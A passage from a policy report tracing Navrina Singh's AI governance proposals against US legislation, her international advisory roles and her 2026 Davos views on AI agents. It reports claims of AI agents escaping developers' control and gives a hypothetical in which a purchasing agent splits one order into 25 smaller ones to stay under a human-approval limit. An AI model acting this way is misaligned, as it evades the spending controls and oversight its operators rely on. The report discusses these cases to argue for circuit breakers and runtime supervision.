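The roadmap is closest to Singh's statement on transparency, for which the senators wanted a common approach with room for rules about particular uses. It differs more on risk. Forum participants had suggested classifying AI systems by computing power, size or use. The working group preferred to focus on a system's capabilities, while Singh thought that risk depends mainly on use. Each approach suits some systems. A credit model is risky because lenders use it to make decisions about people, whereas a model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous almost anywhere. According to Open Legal Blog Archive (2024), the senators recommended nothing specific on how to test and evaluate systems.

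This overlap does not show that Singh influenced the senators. They had heard from more than 150 experts, several of whom wanted similar things, and they did not attribute their recommendations to individuals.

The taxonomy came closest to becoming reality, but the process had started before the forum. On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered NIST to write a generative AI companion to its risk framework. NIST published it in July 2024, with a list of twelve risks. One of them comes from combining components made by different suppliers, which is the problem with the bank's chatbot. The list does not include common measures for comparing companies.

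In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before using it. It also told them to give people a way to appeal when such a system harms them, which is closer to Turner Lee's concern than to Singh's. These requirements apply to the government's own use of AI, whereas Singh had wanted Congress to consider duties for private companies.

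Sandboxes became popular with politicians who wanted less regulation. The Trump administration recommended them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Two months later Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced a Senate bill to let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. Singh had proposed a grace period to help companies reach compliance, but her statement set no time limit. That omission matters more now because a ten-year waiver looks more like an exemption than a grace period.

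On disclosure, the closest match in Congress to Singh's proposals is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026. It would require model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The largest developers would report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to a notice on Capitol Releases. These requirements overlap with Singh's list of artifacts, but the bill covers only the developers of the most advanced models, which leaves out most of the value chain she described. In the mortgage example, it might apply to OpenAI but not to the software firm or the bank.

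The bill would also override some state AI laws and give whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, raised both faults in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The lack of a whistleblower route weakens any system of self-reporting, because employees are often the only people who know that a report is false.

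Congress has been slow to pass any of this. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to put the federal AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre was formerly called the AI Safety Institute, which the 2024 roadmap had proposed funding. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

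Proposals for a powerful regulator, much tougher than Singh's, returned that same month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The bill would supply the consequence that Singh's "litmus test" lacked.

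Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules in place. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes the regulator as a cabinet-level agency, and Reason magazine reported in November 2026 that it would be called the Department of Artificial Intelligence. The agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Singh had also suggested a cabinet-level regulator, but to coordinate a national strategy for leading the world in AI, and she wanted policy guided by hope more than by "fears of the unknown".

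In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office justified the bill by citing recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control, including one involving more than 1,000 OpenAI agents. Sanders and Casar proposed up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, whereas Singh had offered companies a grace period for early mistakes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much support the bill would get. The bill had not become law by early December 2026.

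## International advisory roles, and Singh's views up to 2026

Singh's biographies mention the OECD, the World Economic Forum and the United Nations. Unlike Congress, which had the power to turn her proposals into law, these organizations mostly have to persuade governments to act. All three consult outside experts, and "expert" or "adviser" can mean anything from years on a committee to a single conversation. Singh or her company presumably supplied most of the biographies, so the organizations' own records are better evidence of her role.

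### The OECD's network of experts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, and issues standards that governments adopt voluntarily. A group of experts drafted the proposal that became its AI Principles of May 2019, and the OECD built its present network of AI experts on that group's success. Members advise on the technical, social and business aspects of the OECD's digital policy work. The secretariat picks some of them itself, to balance expertise, gender and region.

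The OECD's *Navrina Singh*, an undated profile, lists her as a member of this network in the business category. Its biography mentions her seat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which she joined in April 2022, and her Mozilla directorship, which ended in May 2023. It was therefore probably written between those dates, and she had probably joined the network by then. The OECD marks some people as former participants but not Singh. That is only weak evidence that she is still a member, because the profile also still lists her Mozilla directorship.

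One biography, AI Speakers Agency's *Navrina Singh*, is more specific and calls her an OECD expert in "AI Risk & Accountability", the name of one of the network's expert groups. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, the group studies how to make the leading risk-management frameworks compatible and promotes accountability for harm. Compatibility matters to a company that has followed NIST's framework in the United States and does not want to repeat the work abroad. Singh's membership is plausible given the subject, but it is unconfirmed. Her OECD profile does not mention a group, while the profile of another expert, from the non-profit Partnership on AI, lists two, including this one. It is also hard to know what she contributed to the network, because the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) include rules on keeping discussions and materials confidential.

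### The World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos, calls Singh a Young Global Leader in its profile *Navrina Singh*. The title comes from a development programme for accomplished people under 40, so it is more an honour than an advisory post. The programme's more than 1,400 members come from over 120 countries and include the former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern, according to the Forum's *Meet the Young Global Leaders Class of 2026* (2026).

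The year of her selection is less certain, but 2017 is more likely than 2018. Stackforce's *Navrina Singh*, a career profile on a third-party site, dates the title from January 2017 to January 2019. But the World Economic Forum (2017) announced that year's class in March and expected its members to work together for five years. January may be a placeholder, because Stackforce gives it as the starting month for most of her earlier jobs. The 2017 announcement named only 19 of the 100 new leaders, so Singh's absence from it does not rule out that year. The World Economic Forum's *From Football to Rocket Science* (2018) gave a much fuller list of the next class, and the only Singh in its North American section is the Canadian politician Jagmeet Singh.

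Biographies also list Singh as a former member of the Forum's Global Future Council on AI and robotics. Such a council has about 20 members, who join by invitation and now serve for two years, according to the World Economic Forum's *GFC 2025 2026 Concept note*. Stackforce dates Singh's membership from August 2017 to April 2018, only eight months. The speakers' agency and the biography on the OECD's site also mention the council, but all three may be based on Singh's own CV. The agency puts the council before the Young Global Leader title, while Stackforce puts it after. The claim is unremarkable and probably true, but the Forum's current profile of her omits it.

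The World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024), a report for policymakers, is firmer evidence of policy work. Its acknowledgements list Singh as a member of the working group that gave feedback on drafts. The report recommends considering sandboxes and agreeing on a taxonomy of risks across borders, both of which she had proposed to the Senate. It is more cautious than she was about a new AI agency, and advises governments to weigh one against regulation by existing bodies. The working group had more than 100 members, so these similarities are weak evidence of her influence. The Forum has also published Singh's article *AI governance's time has come*, about the rapid adoption of AI tools during the pandemic.

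### The United Nations

The claims about the United Nations are the hardest to assess. USC Marshall's *Navrina Singh*, a biography from the business school where she earned her MBA, calls her an adviser to the "UN AI Advisory board". The Org's *Navrina Singh* says she was "appointed as an AI Expert" for it, and the Forum's profile calls her a "UN AI expert". All three mean the UN secretary-general's High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the body's report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it was formed in October 2023 to recommend how countries should govern AI together, and its members served in a personal capacity.

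Singh was not a member of the United Nations' AI advisory body, and these biographies do not say that she was. The UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists 39 people, and she is not among them. She is also not on the membership list in the body's final report of September 2024.

Singh could still have worked for the body, which used people from outside its membership. The United Nations University announced the appointment of one of them, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, as research lead in *Senior UNU-CPR Data Scientist Appointed Research Lead for New UN Advisory Body*. The final report's annexes list consultations with experts but do not name the participants. Stackforce dates Singh's role from March 2024, six months before the final report, so she may have been one of the experts consulted. But Stackforce also shows the role continuing into 2026, which is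 hard to reconcile with the body finishing its report in 2024.

The word "appointed" suggests a more formal role than taking part in a consultation, and a formal appointment would normally leave a public trace. When Singh joined the National AI Advisory Committee, Credo AI published her post *Credo AI’s Founder and CEO Navrina Singh Appointed* (Singh, 2022). The company also announced her place on TIME magazine's list of influential people in AI, as reported in TechIntelPro's *Navrina Singh Named to TIME100 AI List for 2025* (2025). Neither Credo AI nor the UN appears to have announced the UN role. The lack of an announcement would be easier to explain if she took part in a consultation than if she was appointed.

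### Who answers for an AI agent

Singh's policy views since the Senate forum are better documented than her UN role. In *Five Takeaways from Davos 2026*, prompted by the World Economic Forum's January meeting, Singh (2026) set out what she thought companies and governments should do next. She began with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks rather than only producing text or predictions. She wrote that companies were moving from single-task assistants to groups of agents that work together on purchasing, software delivery, risk review and customer service. She argued that agents could already plan, decide and act, but that companies had not worked out who was accountable for them or when a person should step in.

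Singh wanted every AI agent to have a named human owner. She also wanted companies to record how agents reach their decisions, install "circuit breakers" for when agents interact badly, and supervise agents continuously while they run, which she calls runtime governance.

Suppose a manufacturer has one agent that orders parts and another that pays invoices. The second agent is allowed to pay any invoice under $10,000 without human approval. The first needs $200,000 of parts quickly and finds that small orders arrive sooner, so it places 25 orders of $8,000 with the same supplier, and the second pays them all. Both agents have followed their instructions, but nobody at the company has approved spending $200,000.

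Here each named owner would have a good excuse. The purchasing agent's owner never told it to avoid scrutiny, and the payment agent's owner set the limit when people still placed the orders. Somebody needs to own the whole purchasing process, including how the agents affect each other, and Singh did not assign that job. Her other measures would help more. A circuit breaker set to stop payments to one supplier at $50,000 a day would let six orders through and block the seventh. A record of decisions might also show why the agent split the order, if the recorded reasons are the real ones.

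An owner also needs the authority to switch the agent off and enough time to watch it. Otherwise, the company has only chosen whom to blame if something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Ownership inside a company also doesn't settle who compensates people outside it. If a bank's agent wrongly freezes a customer's account, the agent's owner answers to the bank, but the customer needs to know whether to claim against the bank, the firm that built the agent or the developer of the underlying model. In 2023 Singh wanted disclosure from everyone along that chain, but in the Davos post she focused on the organisation that uses the agent.

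Singh wrote that agentic AI fails "because organizations deploy more autonomy than they can govern", not because it is too powerful. This claim is almost impossible to disprove, since any agent that does damage had more autonomy than somebody could govern. It also directs attention to the company's procedures when the fault may lie in the model. If an agent breaks out of its developer's test environment, as in the incidents that Sanders and Casar cited for their bill, the developer needs better containment and training methods more than a named owner.

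Her case for runtime governance is stronger. That month, the World Economic Forum (2026) similarly concluded from international initiatives that the most serious operational risks appear after deployment, as systems adapt or interact with others. In the purchasing example, testing either agent alone would have revealed no problem.

Singapore's government had published more detailed advice on the day before Singh's post. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the country's digital industries, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January. It is voluntary, like NIST's framework, and asks organisations to:

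- limit the risks in advance, by choosing suitable tasks and restricting an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data
- make people meaningfully accountable, for example by deciding at which points an agent needs human approval
- test and control agents throughout their lives
- give the people who use agents the information and training to use them responsibly.

Singh and the Singapore authority agree that people must answer for what agents do. Singapore puts more weight on restricting what an agent can do, and Singh puts more on supervising it while it runs. The manufacturer needs both. Under Singapore's approach, it might have given the purchasing agent a fixed daily budget, which would have kept the agent from spending $200,000 however it divided the orders. Human approval alone would not have been enough, because the company already required it for orders above $10,000 and each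 of the agent's orders was smaller. But the manufacturer can set a sensible budget only for a risk it has foreseen, and supervising the agent while it runs might catch one it hasn't.

### Shadow AI, sovereign AI and policy by use

At a Davos panel, Singh was most interested in the questions about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval or knowledge. She attributed this use not to carelessness but to AI becoming cheap and powerful enough for people to act on their own while their employers were slow to decide on rules. She recommended safe ways for staff to disclose how they use AI, and training in AI's effects and limits as well as in the technology.

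This applies the reasoning behind her sandbox to employees, and it has the same limit. A hospital can promise not to discipline a nurse who pasted patients' records into a chatbot, but it may still have to tell the patients. Singh also wanted employers to use technology to detect shadow AI, which could undermine the promise. Staff who expect their employer to catch them anyway may disclose more, or they may switch to their own phones.

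Governments wanted sovereign AI, which means depending less on other countries for computing power, energy and other AI resources. Singh quoted Denise Wong of the Singapore authority, who said that countries want to "preserve our way of life". Singh's practical advice was about where to keep data and computers. She said national security systems should run on a government's own premises with no outside connection, while a health service might need secure flows of data. This would protect secrets but do little to preserve a way of life, because a foreign model on a local server still has the language skills and values that its developer gave it. Singh acknowledged that AI should reflect local languages and cultures, but she gave no method for achieving this. She also announced that Credo AI would host an event on AI governance for the Global South in February 2026, linked to India's AI summit.

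Singh thought regulation should depend on how people use AI. She criticised the "peanut butter approach", which spreads the same requirements over every system, and wanted common principles such as fairness and accountability with separate rules for each sector. She had made the same argument in 2022 about loans and cancer scans, but agents make it harder to apply. A credit model has one use, so a regulator knows which rules cover it, whereas an office agent with access to email, payments and personnel files might book a flight and then rank job applicants. Either the applicable rules must change with the agent's task, or the company must restrict the agent to certain tasks, as Singapore recommends.

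### Public mandates and business advantage

Much of what Singh told Congress in 2022 and 2023 reappears in the Davos post, but her main requests of government do not:

| Subject | To Congress, 2022–2023 | After Davos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Different measures for different uses | The same, with rules for each sector |
| Evaluation | Throughout a system's life, with an impact assessment before release | Continuous supervision of running agents |
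| Disclosure | Compulsory and regular | Records that let a company explain its agents' actions; no call for compulsory publication |
| Regulator | A new federal agency or Cabinet-level post | No mention |
| Sandboxes | A grace period without penalties | Controlled trials of beneficial uses |

The Davos post is subtitled "The Year Trusted AI Becomes Your Growth Engine" and ends by inviting readers to contact Credo AI about turning trust into a "competitive advantage". *Navrina Singh*, a biography from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also presents trust as a "strategic advantage". Singh still wanted "strong regulatory guardrails" to protect children, and wrote that regulation can improve security in critical uses of AI.

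The difference may be mostly due to her audience. Singh was addressing legislators in 2022 and 2023, and executives who can buy software in 2026. Even her Senate statement had promoted Credo AI's reports as good for a startup's marketability. A new federal regulator also probably looked less attainable under the Trump administration than it had in 2023. One post is not enough to show that she had given up on compulsory disclosure.

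The business argument works only with something like that disclosure, however, because good governance wins customers only if they can tell it from bad governance. Suppose one lender spends heavily on testing its loan model and a rival spends the same amount on advertising its "trusted AI". If neither publishes its error rates, the rival may look more trustworthy. A careful buyer would ask both for their figures, but Singh told the House subcommittee in 2022 that companies were reluctant to share such figures.
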